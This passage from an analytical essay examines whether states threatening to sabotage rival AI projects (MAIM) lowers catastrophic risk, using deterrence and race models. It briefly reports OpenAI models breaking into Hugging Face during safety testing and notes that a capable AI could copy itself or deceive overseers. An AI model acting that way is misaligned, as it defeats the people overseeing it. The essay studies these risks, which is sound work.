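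Strikes on the chip supply chain prevent a rival from replacing lost compute. There are ten or fewer of the most advanced chip factories and packaging plants, and destroying them would probably cut the supply of new compute by more than 90 per cent for years. But these strikes work best early on, before there is much evidence that AI is dangerous enough to justify them. By the time that evidence arrives, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs.

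The victim can also respond. In one version of the model, its government gives the leading laboratory nine-tenths of all surviving and future compute and has it do only AI research. This almost cancels the effect of combined strikes on data centres and factories. If the attacker hits only the supply chain, the leading laboratory can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. The author suggests that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, might speed up the leading American project in this way, which would make *d* negative.

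In the model, an attack in the last year before the rival would have finished delays superintelligence by at most three years. The author roughly estimates that strikes in general cause a delay of one to five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* allows a crude check. It estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, and that this gives it a lead of one or two years. Destroying 90 per cent of a country's compute would also leave it with a tenth, so by that estimate the delay would be about a year or two if the country could not quickly replace its losses.

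To convert a delay in years into *d*, suppose the rival is equally likely to finish in each of the next ten years. A one-year delay pushes a tenth of its chance past the end of the period, so *d* is 0.1. A three-year delay makes *d* 0.3, and a five-year delay makes it 0.5. Over a twenty-year period, these figures would halve. By this measure, even the heaviest strikes would leave a determined rival with a good chance of finishing within the period.

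The model probably understates the delay in some respects. The author assumes the victim builds as fast after the attack as before it, although investors might refuse to pay for buildings that foreign missiles are likely to hit. In the model, the attacker also leaves power stations and researchers alone. On the other hand, the author assumes the strikes succeed. An attacker would have to hit several dozen sites in a country that may have nuclear weapons, and destroy several separate buildings at some of them. The author considers a Chinese attack on this scale almost infeasible, because the United States has more targets and Chinese forces have less reach.

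The model covers only physical attacks, and its author accepts that milder measures, such as cyberattacks or economic sanctions, might deter a rival more cheaply. Nobody has published comparable figures for those measures, so the claim that covert sabotage alone would hold back a large project rests mostly on judgement.

### Whether a state would carry out its threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a government would risk an attack while most people still see training an AI model as ordinary business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. The attacker would also have to be very confident that the rival was about to dominate it. China's leaders might decide that a possible American victory in AI was less bad than a nuclear war.

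The stronger American threats to retaliate against sabotage are, the less a rival's threat of sabotage can slow American projects. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of a successful vague threat is the possibility of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks on the American power grid. If that possibility protects the grid, it may protect American data centres as well. Wildeford and Delaney raise the same problem, citing the United States' 2018 nuclear policy. More recently, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommended that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state stole AI models or attacked AI infrastructure. The detailed policy would be largely secret, and the public version would be deliberately less specific.

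A physical attack might also be mistaken for a nuclear one. According to Delaney, the United States could not be sure that a strike with China's longest-range missiles was non-nuclear. China might therefore rule out the heaviest attacks even if it was willing to hit data centres with conventional explosives.

On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, Help Net Security reports. The attacks caused regional outages, a much smaller effect than a halt to AI research. They show that at least one government will attack an American company's computing sites, but they are weaker evidence about whether one nuclear power would do so on another's soil.

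Abecassis and Delaney both think a government can make its threats more believable by climbing an escalation ladder, because a state that has already carried out minor sabotage looks readier to do more. One commenter on Delaney's essay gives a 95 per cent chance that China would use the lower rungs if it were worried enough, but only 20 per cent that it would move on to direct strikes. If that is right, a rival is most likely to believe the threats that would delay it least.

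### Stopping may cost as much as being stopped

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raise a problem that would remain even if every threat were credible. Stopping an AI project and having it sabotaged both mean "loss of the program", in their words as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, but a state that carries on has at least some chance of finishing.

Schelling's condition for a successful threat leads to the same conclusion. The chance of punishment must exceed 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is the rival's loss from punishment as a share of the prize. If sabotage destroys only a project the rival would otherwise have given up, *X* is 0 and the chance would have to be more than 100 per cent. If the rival would also waste money worth a twentieth of the prize, *X* is 0.05, and the threat works only if sabotage is more than 95 per cent likely to succeed. For a threat with a 50 per cent chance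 to deter, the rival would have to lose an amount equal to the prize, as well as the prize itself.

Very few forms of sabotage are reliable enough on their own, so the threatener would also have to threaten punishment. Abecassis reaches this conclusion too, and warns that adding punishment would turn a fairly stable policy of denial into a much more dangerous one. The threatener would have to threaten the rival's wider economy or armed forces, not just its AI project.

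The argument assumes that a state which stops gets nothing in return. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also agree to limit its own projects. Stopping would then protect the United States from Chinese domination, which sabotage on its own would not. Let *V* be the value of this mutual halt, on the scale where winning is worth 1. If *X* is 0, the rival does better by stopping when the chance of successful sabotage is above 1 − *V*. For example, if a mutual halt is worth half as much as winning, the chance has to be above 50 per cent.

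The same formula shows why an unconditional demand to stop would fail. If the rival expects the threatener to go on and win, stopping is worse for the rival than having both projects fail, so *V* is below 0. Even a threat of sabotage that was certain to succeed would then give the rival no reason to stop. Similarly, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will keep racing even if catastrophe is likely, because they think certain defeat is worse.

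Real leaders do not weigh risks and gains so precisely, which is why Abecassis includes the seventh condition. He thinks a cautious government might give up a project that looked likely to fail, even if the expected gains justified the risk. But fear of a rival's superintelligence could make leaders take risks they would normally refuse, and a government might let private companies continue because it was afraid of ruining its only chance to win. He also doubts that China or the United States is content enough with the present balance of power to accept a permanent stalemate.

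Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply to Rehman and colleagues is that threats need not halt a rival's project completely. They hope to steer the rival away from a recursion, which takes a much weaker threat because the rival can change its methods without abandoning the project. They also doubt that a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected escalating resistance.

### What protection costs the rival

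A rival that ignores every warning still has to protect itself. For a large project, that might mean screening staff, cutting its most important computers off from the internet, spreading its chips over several sites or building underground. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a rival accepts these burdens and refuses all inspections and talks, other states learn that its intentions are hostile.

Spending on protection against sabotage would probably not, by itself, delay a rich project for long. If a tenfold difference in compute is worth one or two years of progress, as Astral Codex Ten estimates, a project that spent half its computing budget on protection would lose roughly four to seven months. The delays from building underground sites and from limiting how freely researchers share results are harder to estimate.

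Some of this spending would happen without any threat, so only the extra protection counts towards *d*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly favourable to deterrence, points out that security at large, state-backed projects will probably become much stricter anyway. It also predicts that better, AI-assisted surveillance will make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. The attacker would then have to choose between open force and doing nothing.

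A rival that protects its project against sabotage slows itself at first but becomes harder to slow later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, describes the narrow range of security in which threats of sabotage would work. Security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival states to watch the project and interfere with it. The agenda also warns that governments may be too slow to develop the necessary methods, so a project could pass through that range before any government was ready to sabotage it.

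Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that governments make the AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. If the United States succeeded, *d* would fall for any state that threatened to sabotage its projects.

### Bigger data centres and cheaper training

Companies are putting most of each country's AI chips into larger and larger data centres, which makes the targets fewer and easier to find. The strike model's author extrapolates this trend and expects a few dozen sites to hold most of a country's compute. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that rivals could keep lists of such sites, as the Cold War powers kept lists of missile silos and airfields. It also describes a cheaper method, in which a foreign state stirs up existing local anger about data centres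 and the power and water projects they depend on. That might delay construction without a physical attack.

Better algorithms reduce the hardware needed to reach a given ability. The reader who commented on Delaney's essay estimates that algorithms are becoming about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about 4 million dollars in five years. In two years, a hidden site with a ninth of the chips could match today's largest projects. The reader expects secret projects to become practical during the 2030s, after which a government might discover a rival's dangerous system only when training was half finished or complete.

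For the next few years, concentration probably matters more than efficiency, because the newest systems still need very large amounts of compute and developers who want to stay ahead have little reason to use less. Over a decade, efficiency seems likely to matter more. *Against racing to AGI* also notes that some progress does not depend on large clusters in particular places, and concludes that deterrence could hold back the most advanced systems for a while but is unlikely to stop AI permanently. A threat made today could therefore have a larger *d* over five years than over fifteen. Efficiency gains also weaken the model's strongest strategy, since a rival that needs fewer chips cares less if the factories that make them are destroyed.

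### Delaney's estimate

Delaney combines most of these doubts into a single probability by giving a figure for each of three claims:

- China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. He puts this at about 70 per cent.
- If so, China will act against American projects and delay them by at least six months. He puts this at about 60 per cent.
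- If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He puts this at about 60 per cent as well.

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 by 0.6 gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, and possibly by much longer. But the second claim already includes the six-month delay, so by his definitions the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, whether or not the United States then gives way. The 25 per cent is better read as the chance that sabotage leads to American restraint.

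Readers of the essay disagreed with its first figure, a 70 per cent chance of Chinese alarm. The one who expects low-level sabotage puts it at 90 per cent, because AI systems that can hack networks or help to make biological weapons would worry Beijing long before superintelligence arrived. With 95 per cent for the second claim and 70 per cent for the third, this reader gets about 60 per cent overall. The same reader gives 17 per cent for extreme measures, although the stated figures multiply to about 13. Another reader thinks 70 per cent for Chinese alarm is much too high, because senior party officials will find talk of superintelligence outlandish and confident technology executives will always be able to tell them that China is only slightly behind. An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, says that the Chinese leadership's secrecy makes its views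 hard to judge, but that rapid progress in American laboratories could force it to reconsider.

We can get a rough *d* from Delaney's figures by assuming how long the delays last, which he does not estimate. Suppose China is already alarmed, and the United States is equally likely to finish at any time in the next ten years. If sabotage delays it by six months and nothing else changes, *d* is 0.05 when the sabotage works. It works 60 per cent of the time, so the average is 0.03. Suppose also that in the 36 per cent of cases where the United States backs down as well, the two countries agree to slow down for five years. The average *d* then rises to about 0.19, and the break-even safety cost rises from about 3 to 24 per cent. Almost all the extra slowing comes from the agreement, so the strongest part of Hendrycks and Khoja's case may be their claim that threats can bring rivals to negotiate.

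## Which project leads after a slowdown, and what the delay is worth

The single-project formula includes only the danger from the rival's system. A state that threatens sabotage usually has its own AI project, and other countries may have theirs. If sabotage slows one project, another may finish first, and the risk then depends on how careful the other project is.

### Two projects instead of one

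Take an invented case. Project A has a 40 per cent chance of being the first to build a dangerous system in the next ten years, and its system would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Project B is smaller and less careful. It has a 10 per cent chance of building first, and its system would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.11.

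B's government now threatens A. A's chance of building first falls to 20 per cent, and B's rises to 25 per cent because it has less competition. The chance that anyone builds a dangerous system has fallen from 50 to 45 per cent, but the total risk is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.115.

The threat halved A's chances and left the world slightly worse off.

The outcome depends on how much of A's lost chance passes to B. A lost 20 percentage points and B gained 15, so three-quarters passed. The threat lowers the total risk only if this share is smaller than A's danger divided by B's, which is 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds, so here it does not. If B were twice as dangerous as A, the limit would be a half. If B were the safer of the two, the threat would lower the risk even if all of A's lost chance passed to B. A government that makes threats will probably assume that its own project is the safer one,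 and its rival will probably assume the same about its own.

### How the gap between projects affects safety

The example fixes each project's danger in advance, but how careful a developer is may depend on how close its competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds first. That team's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

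A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The closest version to MAIM is the one in which every team knows every other team's capability, because MAIM depends on states being able to watch one another's projects. In that version the most capable team always wins. If its lead over the second team is Δ, its safety level is

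s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

The formula follows from the second team's choice. To overtake the leader, it would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would then be roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, so the leader's safety level *s* can be at most Δ/*e*.

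Suppose A has a capability of 1.0, B has 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. A leads by 0.4, so its safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues did not model sabotage, but their formula shows what happens when it lowers one team's capability:

| Target of sabotage | A's capability | B's capability | Leader | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.0 | 0.6 | A, by 0.4 | 20% |
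| A, slightly | 0.8 | 0.6 | A, by 0.2 | 60% |
| A, until level with B | 0.6 | 0.6 | Neither | 100% |
| A, heavily | 0.2 | 0.6 | B, by 0.4 | 20% |
| A, almost completely | 0.1 | 0.6 | B, by 0.5 | 0% |
| B, slightly | 1.0 | 0.5 | A, by 0.5 | 0% |

Slowing the follower a little removes the danger, but slowing the leader by twice as much triples it, and the danger keeps rising with longer delays until the two projects are level. Sabotaging the leader is harmless only if the delay is so long that the follower gains a comfortable lead. Most sabotage would delay a project by months or a few years, so the second and third rows are more realistic than the fifth.

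The percentages should not be taken literally, because the model assumes that some team always finishes. Sabotage in the model therefore cannot reduce the chance that anyone builds a dangerous system, which is the main benefit its advocates hope for. In reality, that benefit would offset some of the harm. By the earlier break-even formula, a threat that triples the danger of the first system helps only if it also cuts the chance that anyone finishes to less than a third of what it would otherwise be.

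A threat could also do harm without slowing anyone, by making the two sides more hostile. With the original gap of 0.4, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers A's safety level to 0.5 and raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 50 per cent.

The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams and what they know about each other's capabilities. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an average chance of disaster of 42 per cent for two teams and 67 per cent for five. Sabotage that scattered a national effort among competing laboratories would therefore increase the danger, while a threat that made a government merge them might reduce it. Two teams that know only their own capabilities have a 56 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 42 per cent if each also knows the other's, which supports the case for openness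 under MAIM. But when enmity is at its maximum and capabilities are spread between 0 and 2, openness raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent.

### Whether a close race is more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one. In their model, two states learn about a risky technology, passing through three levels of knowledge. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the third level can deploy the technology without risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

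They compare a tie, where both states are at the second level, with a gap, where one is at the second level and the other at the first. The gap is more dangerous if enmity is high and the laggard's crude version has a fair chance of working. Such a laggard expects to lose if it waits, so it gambles on a technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could deploy something just as powerful with much less risk. In one of their numerical cases, the chance of disaster per attempt falls from 11 to 1 per cent. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win by gambling, it holds back, and the tie is more dangerous.

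The two models therefore have opposite implications for sabotaging a follower. In *Racing to the Precipice*, sabotage always makes the leader safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, sabotage can make a cautious rival that was level with the leader fall behind and take desperate risks, unless the damage is so great that the rival gives up. The models differ because the second team in *Racing to the Precipice* never builds anything. The leader takes fewer precautions because that team might rush, but the team itself never wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard can deploy and sometimes does. Which model fits superintelligence better depends on whether a project that is behind could win by taking more risk. An intelligence recursion might make this possible, since a laggard could hand its research over to AI systems before it knew how to supervise them.

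Stafford and colleagues' result is a weaker argument for sabotaging the leader than it looks. In their model, the gap closes because the laggard learns more. Sabotage closes it by taking hardware or finished work away from the leader, which leaves the laggard with only the version it barely understands. Stealing the leader's research would fit the model better. Stafford and colleagues are cautious about adjusting the gap from outside and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. Lower enmity never raises the danger in either model.

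*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models when two states would choose to pause rather than race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Pausing carries no such risk. The states' choices depend crucially on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with a safe victory, whose value the model sets at 1.

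Suppose that the winner takes everything and that both states have a fairly clear idea of what superintelligence requires. For two evenly matched states, the formulas in the paper give these results:

- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, both racing and both pausing are stable, and which one happens depends on trust.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

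The results change if one state is far enough ahead to win 90 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. The leader then pauses, whatever its rival does, if a catastrophe is at least about as bad as a safe victory is good. The laggard keeps racing unless a catastrophe is at least about 3.7 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

Suppose that sabotage erases this lead. If both states put the badness of a catastrophe at 1.2, only the laggard raced before the sabotage. It won about a third of the time, so the risk was about 5 per cent. After the sabotage, both race and the risk is 15 per cent. If they put the badness at 2, they might then both race, or they might settle on a pause that neither could gain by breaking. Such a pause was impossible while one of them was far behind. Closing the gap can therefore start a race or make an agreement possible, depending on how much both sides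 fear losing control.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced project is ahead of safety research, so a follower adds no danger by catching up. In one equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it draws level, so both firms pause only when they are level, which they do if they are not too far ahead of safety research. The firms race when the danger is low, pause when it is high, and could do either in between.

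Roussel and colleagues, like Fudenberg and Koh, assume that greater danger makes racing less attractive. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this may not hold once a race is under way. If a developer expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway, it faces the catastrophe whether it waits or not. The harm from the catastrophe then cancels out of its decision, leaving only the advantage of being first. This creates what Tan calls a "suicide region", a set of conditions under which both sides deploy even though the expected outcome is a loss.

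In Tan's model, a cost that falls only on the developer that deploys does not cancel out. Tan has legal liability in mind, but sabotage is also a private cost, so threatening it could restrain a developer that the shared danger does not. Tan calculates that the private cost must reach twice each side's loss from the catastrophe before the suicide region disappears. If the catastrophe is human extinction, losing a research project or even several data centres is nowhere near that. A threat might do more if it convinced a developer that its rival would also be stopped, because Tan's result depends on each side expecting the other to carry on.

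The players in these five models choose how fast to work, how carefully to work, or when to deploy, and none can attack a rival's project. The models can show what a race looks like after sabotage has changed the gap between projects, but they leave out the possibility that a leader would keep a smaller lead because it feared sabotage.

### One-sided and mutual threats

Sabotaging a single project can delay the most advanced AI only until the next project catches up. If A is a year ahead of B and sabotage sets A back by three years, B builds an equally advanced system one year later than A would have. If the United States leads China by one or two years, as Astral Codex Ten estimates, a Chinese campaign against American projects could delay the most advanced AI by at most that long, assuming China carried on at full speed. American sabotage of a Chinese project that was behind would not delay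 the most advanced AI. Any benefit would have to come from widening the gap, and the models give different answers on whether a wider gap lowers the risk.

An example with invented numbers, based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, shows how much a delay can reduce the risk. Suppose that a racing project advances by one unit a year and safety research by half a unit, that project A starts one unit ahead of safety research, and that the risk of disaster is 5 per cent a year for each unit of that lead. If A races for two years, the risk over that time is about 14 per cent, and A ends up two units ahead. If sabotage stops A for two years and no other project is close, safety research catches up completely and the risk over that time is about 5 per cent. The risk is not zero because the system that A has already built remains dangerous until safety research catches up.

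If A stalls while B is half a year behind and keeps racing, B overtakes A after six months. The risk over the two years is then about 10 per cent, and the most advanced system ends up one and a half units ahead of safety, a wider gap than at the start.

MAIM is meant to be mutual, so Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count it as a way of racing in *Against racing to AGI*. A racer tries to slow its competitors while speeding up its own work, but mutual deterrence slows both sides. Suppose threats cut both projects' chances in the first example by 30 per cent, so that A's falls to 0.28 and B's to 0.07. The total risk then falls from 0.11 to 0.077, because no chance shifts from a slowed project to a more dangerous one.

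Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set out the incentives in a table whose numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A state gains nothing by racing against a rival that is holding back, but it does worse by holding back against a rival that is racing, so mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last. A threat that makes racing alone worth even slightly less than 3 gives each side a reason to hold back as long as the other does. Stopping a state from racing against a rival that is already racing takes a far heavier punishment, one that makes racing worth less than 0.

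Mutual threats may still be unequal. The model of missile strikes suggested that China would find it much harder to destroy American data centres than the reverse, and the United States may also harden its own projects while continuing to threaten others. A threat that both governments call mutual could then slow only one of them. Avoiding dramatic hardening, as Hendrycks and Khoja ask states to do, would therefore also help to keep the slowdown two-sided.

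Setting both teams back equally can still change the gap between them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, taking the same amount of capability from both teams leaves the leader's safety unchanged, but halving both teams' capability also halves the lead. In the worked example above, that halving raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 60 per cent. Strikes that destroyed the same proportion of each country's chips would be closer to the second case.

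When two rivals deter each other, the length of the delay also depends on how far behind other countries are. If a third country is two years behind both rivals and nobody threatens it, a mutual slowdown can delay the frontier by two years at most.

### What safety research can do with the time

Delaying a system that will eventually be built lowers the risk only if the system is safer when it arrives. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several other AI companies supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to make slower development possible. Critics answered that government intervention might mainly protect the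 companies that already lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why more time should help. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI. They therefore know less about safety at every stage, including when the most dangerous systems arrive. A race also gives companies a reason to put staff and computing power into capability instead of safety.

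The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between an AI developer's safety range, the most capable system it can handle safely, and its capability frontier, the most capable system it has built. Tests can warn that the frontier is about to pass the safety range, but the warning helps only if the developer can stop. A delay gives researchers time to extend the range, and a credible threat of sabotage might give a developer a reason to stop when a test fails.

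The main objection is that safety research may depend on the capability that sabotage holds back. Methods that work on today's systems may fail on much more capable ones, and nobody can check until those systems exist. Some companies also hope to use advanced AI to do much of this research. If safety research could progress only through better AI, it would stop when AI development stopped, and the delay would be worth nothing.

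Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this but reply that much of the necessary work is political. Parliaments need time to pass laws, and governments need time to negotiate treaties and build ways to verify compliance. Better AI models speed this up only slightly. Their reply is persuasive for misuse and war, but less so for misalignment, because no treaty can fix a misaligned superintelligence once somebody has built it. They leave open whether deterrence would raise or lower the overall risk from misaligned AI.

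They don't estimate what a month or a year of extra research is worth, and neither do the race models. Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, assumes a fixed speed for safety research. We can still calculate how fast research would have to progress to offset the safety cost of a threat. The table shows the largest safety cost, *h*, that the delay can offset, assuming that sabotage only postpones the system and that each extra year of research removes a fixed share of the remaining danger.

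| Length of delay | Research removes 10% of the danger a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 12% | 41% |
| 1 year | 11% | 25% | 100% |
| 3 years | 37% | 95% | 700% |

If an extra year cut the danger by a fifth, a six-month delay, the shortest that Delaney counted, would be worthwhile only if the threat made the project no more than 12 per cent more dangerous. If half of all safety progress depends on studying more capable AI, a year's delay removes only about half as much danger, and the limits on added danger are closer to those in the first column. Long delays can offset a large increase in danger even when safety research is slow, but the estimates of what sabotage could do suggest that long delays would also need an agreement.

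### Whether the research reaches the project that finishes first

The extra research reduces risk only if the project that builds the system uses it. In the two-project example after the threat, the total risk was 0.115, and most of it came from B. If the research could cut either project's danger by a fifth, the total would fall to 0.107 if only A used it, 0.100 if only B did, and 0.092 if both did. Better methods at a careful project therefore do less good when sabotage has made a careless project the likely winner instead.

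This gives a state that slows its rival a reason to share safety research with it. But Stafford and colleagues show that sharing can increase the total risk of disaster. In one of their cases, where enmity is low, states choose a weaker version of a new technology or wait if each attempt has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If research lowers that chance to less than about 17 per cent, both states use the most powerful version at every stage of the race, and the total risk goes up. Further safety improvements then reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to publish until they have made a large advance. They also find that sharing is more likely to help between bitter enemies, who may already be willing to deploy their most dangerous systems.

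A project can read published research without cooperating with anyone. But some of the most useful safety work consists of examining a particular system, and outside researchers can do that only if they know the project exists and its developers give them access.

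## How a threat can make the rival's system less safe

A developer that fears sabotage may rush its work, hide it, divert money from safety research to protection, or carry on with a system that an attacker has secretly damaged. Each reaction could raise *h*, the safety cost. Writers on MAIM have described most of these reactions, but they seldom explain how they could lead to an accident. Delaney says that AI work might move underground after an attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that protection would reduce research budgets, but neither asks how this would affect the finished system's safety. Much of the case that threats raise *h* is therefore inference, and the best evidence comes from companies competing for customers, not from projects under threat of attack.

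### Rushing to finish

Final testing comes late, when the developer already has a working system. If the developer expects sabotage, it might lose that system during any extra month of testing, so cutting tests is an obvious way to save time. One reader of Delaney's essay came close to making this point by predicting that a hidden project would finish quickly and under great pressure.

An invented example shows when a threat would have this effect. A developer has trained a system that has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster if released now. Six months of testing and repairs would cut that to 20 per cent, but an attack before release would end the project, which the developer considers as bad as a disaster. Releasing now gives a 70 per cent chance of avoiding both outcomes. Testing first gives a chance of 80 per cent times the chance of getting through the six months without an attack.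 The developer will therefore test only if the chance of an attack is below about 2.2 per cent a month. Above that, it will release the system without the testing and repairs.

| Chance of attack each month | Does the developer test? | Chance that the project finishes | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | 100% | 20% |
| 2% | Yes | 70% | 14% |
| 2.5% | No | 74% | 22% |
| 5% | No | 54% | 16% |

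A weak threat lowers the risk because the developer still tests. A slightly stronger threat makes the developer skip the tests, which raises the risk above its level with no threat. The risk falls below 20 per cent again only when the chance of an attack exceeds about 3.3 per cent a month. In this example, the most harmful threats are strong enough to make the developer skip the tests but too weak to stop the project.

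The example probably exaggerates the pressure to skip final tests. A developer can copy a trained model and store it elsewhere, and most sabotage would delay a project, not end it. A developer that knows this has more reason to rush training, when it still depends on its data centres, than to cut the tests that follow.

There is good evidence that developers shorten testing when they are in a hurry. Axios reported in July 2026, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limits, so they cannot run large tests in the time they have. Thorough tests are also becoming very expensive. One evaluation company found that to build a harder test of hacking skills, it would have to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities,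 which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

The people Axios interviewed blamed the race to market, the cost of computing and the voluntary nature of the tests, and none mentioned sabotage. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, said that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. His explanation makes it plausible that a government in a hurry would also cut testing. But a threat can add only limited harm, because testers who already get only days have little time left to lose.

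Some of the danger arises before the final tests. A week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that a clever misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. If so, a developer that hurries may do the most damage by skimping on monitoring and on isolating its test computers, long before anyone decides whether to postpone a release.

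Safety work can also fall behind AI development when nobody deliberately cuts it. If AI systems speed up AI research, developers may struggle to devise and test new safeguards before the next generation arrives, and governments may notice new dangers too late. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls this adaptation lag. The paper summarises what 20 experts agreed at a two-day workshop, and it presents rapid self-improvement as a speculative possibility. A threat would add to the lag only if it made developers work faster, and advocates of such threats expect them to slow developers down.

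### Hiding from helpers as well as attackers

Delaney suggests that if the American government thought China would very probably attack and the United States would then back down, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. The blogger Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the rewards for secrecy "immense". He notes that some countries and groups have hidden or fortified military work or placed it among civilians, and that several governments moved nuclear work underground. When he wrote, nobody was trying very hard to hide AI projects.

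Both think that threatened developers may hide their work. Neither says that hiding would make accidents more likely, but secrecy keeps out outsiders, who find faults that people inside a project miss or would prefer to ignore.

A project that became secret would first lose its independent testers. According to Clymer and colleagues, the American and British government institutes that tested AI models in early 2025 examined them only before external release, and had no way to track systems that companies used internally. A secret military project might never release its system, so these institutes might never test it. Its government could appoint testers with security clearances, but they would work for the same officials who wanted the system quickly.

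A threat of sabotage would also discourage a developer from sharing reports of accidents, even if everyone already knew about its project. Hendrycks and Khoja give fear of losing control as one reason to sabotage a rival, so a developer that admitted to a narrow escape would be giving its rivals a reason to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, lists a database of misalignment failures and better ways of reporting incidents among the work that still needs doing, so the loss would be smaller today than it might be later.

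A threat of sabotage might also lead a developer to ignore warnings from abroad. If a foreign intelligence service found a dangerous fault in the developer's system and reported it, the developer could easily take the warning for a trick to slow it down.

Secrecy is more dangerous for AI than for nuclear weapons because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, nuclear weapons cannot launch themselves. A sufficiently capable AI system might copy itself to other computers or deceive the people in charge of it, and outsiders could not help to shut it down if they did not know where it was. Barnett and Scher ask whether there would be several independent ways to switch off a data centre in an emergency. A bunker with its own power supply would remove some of the most obvious ones.

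How much safety a developer loses by hiding depends on whom it hides from. Clymer and colleagues want developers to tell their own governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk, and a project could do this without telling other countries. If the home government has independent experts and is prepared to stop the work, hiding from other countries might reduce safety only slightly. If the home government is demanding speed, foreign observers may be the only people with an interest in warning about the risk.

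Concealment also makes mistaken attacks more likely, because it makes a rival's progress harder to judge, the problem Arnold raised in AI Frontiers. For this reason, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends agreements against secrecy before anyone has much to hide. Governments could, for example, ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines, or track the location of every AI chip. Such agreements would be much harder to reach once a government suspected its rival already had a hidden site.

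### What protection takes from safety work

Hendrycks and Khoja count the cost of protecting against sabotage as a point in MAIM's favour, but they do not say which research would be cut back as a result, and the effect on safety depends on that.

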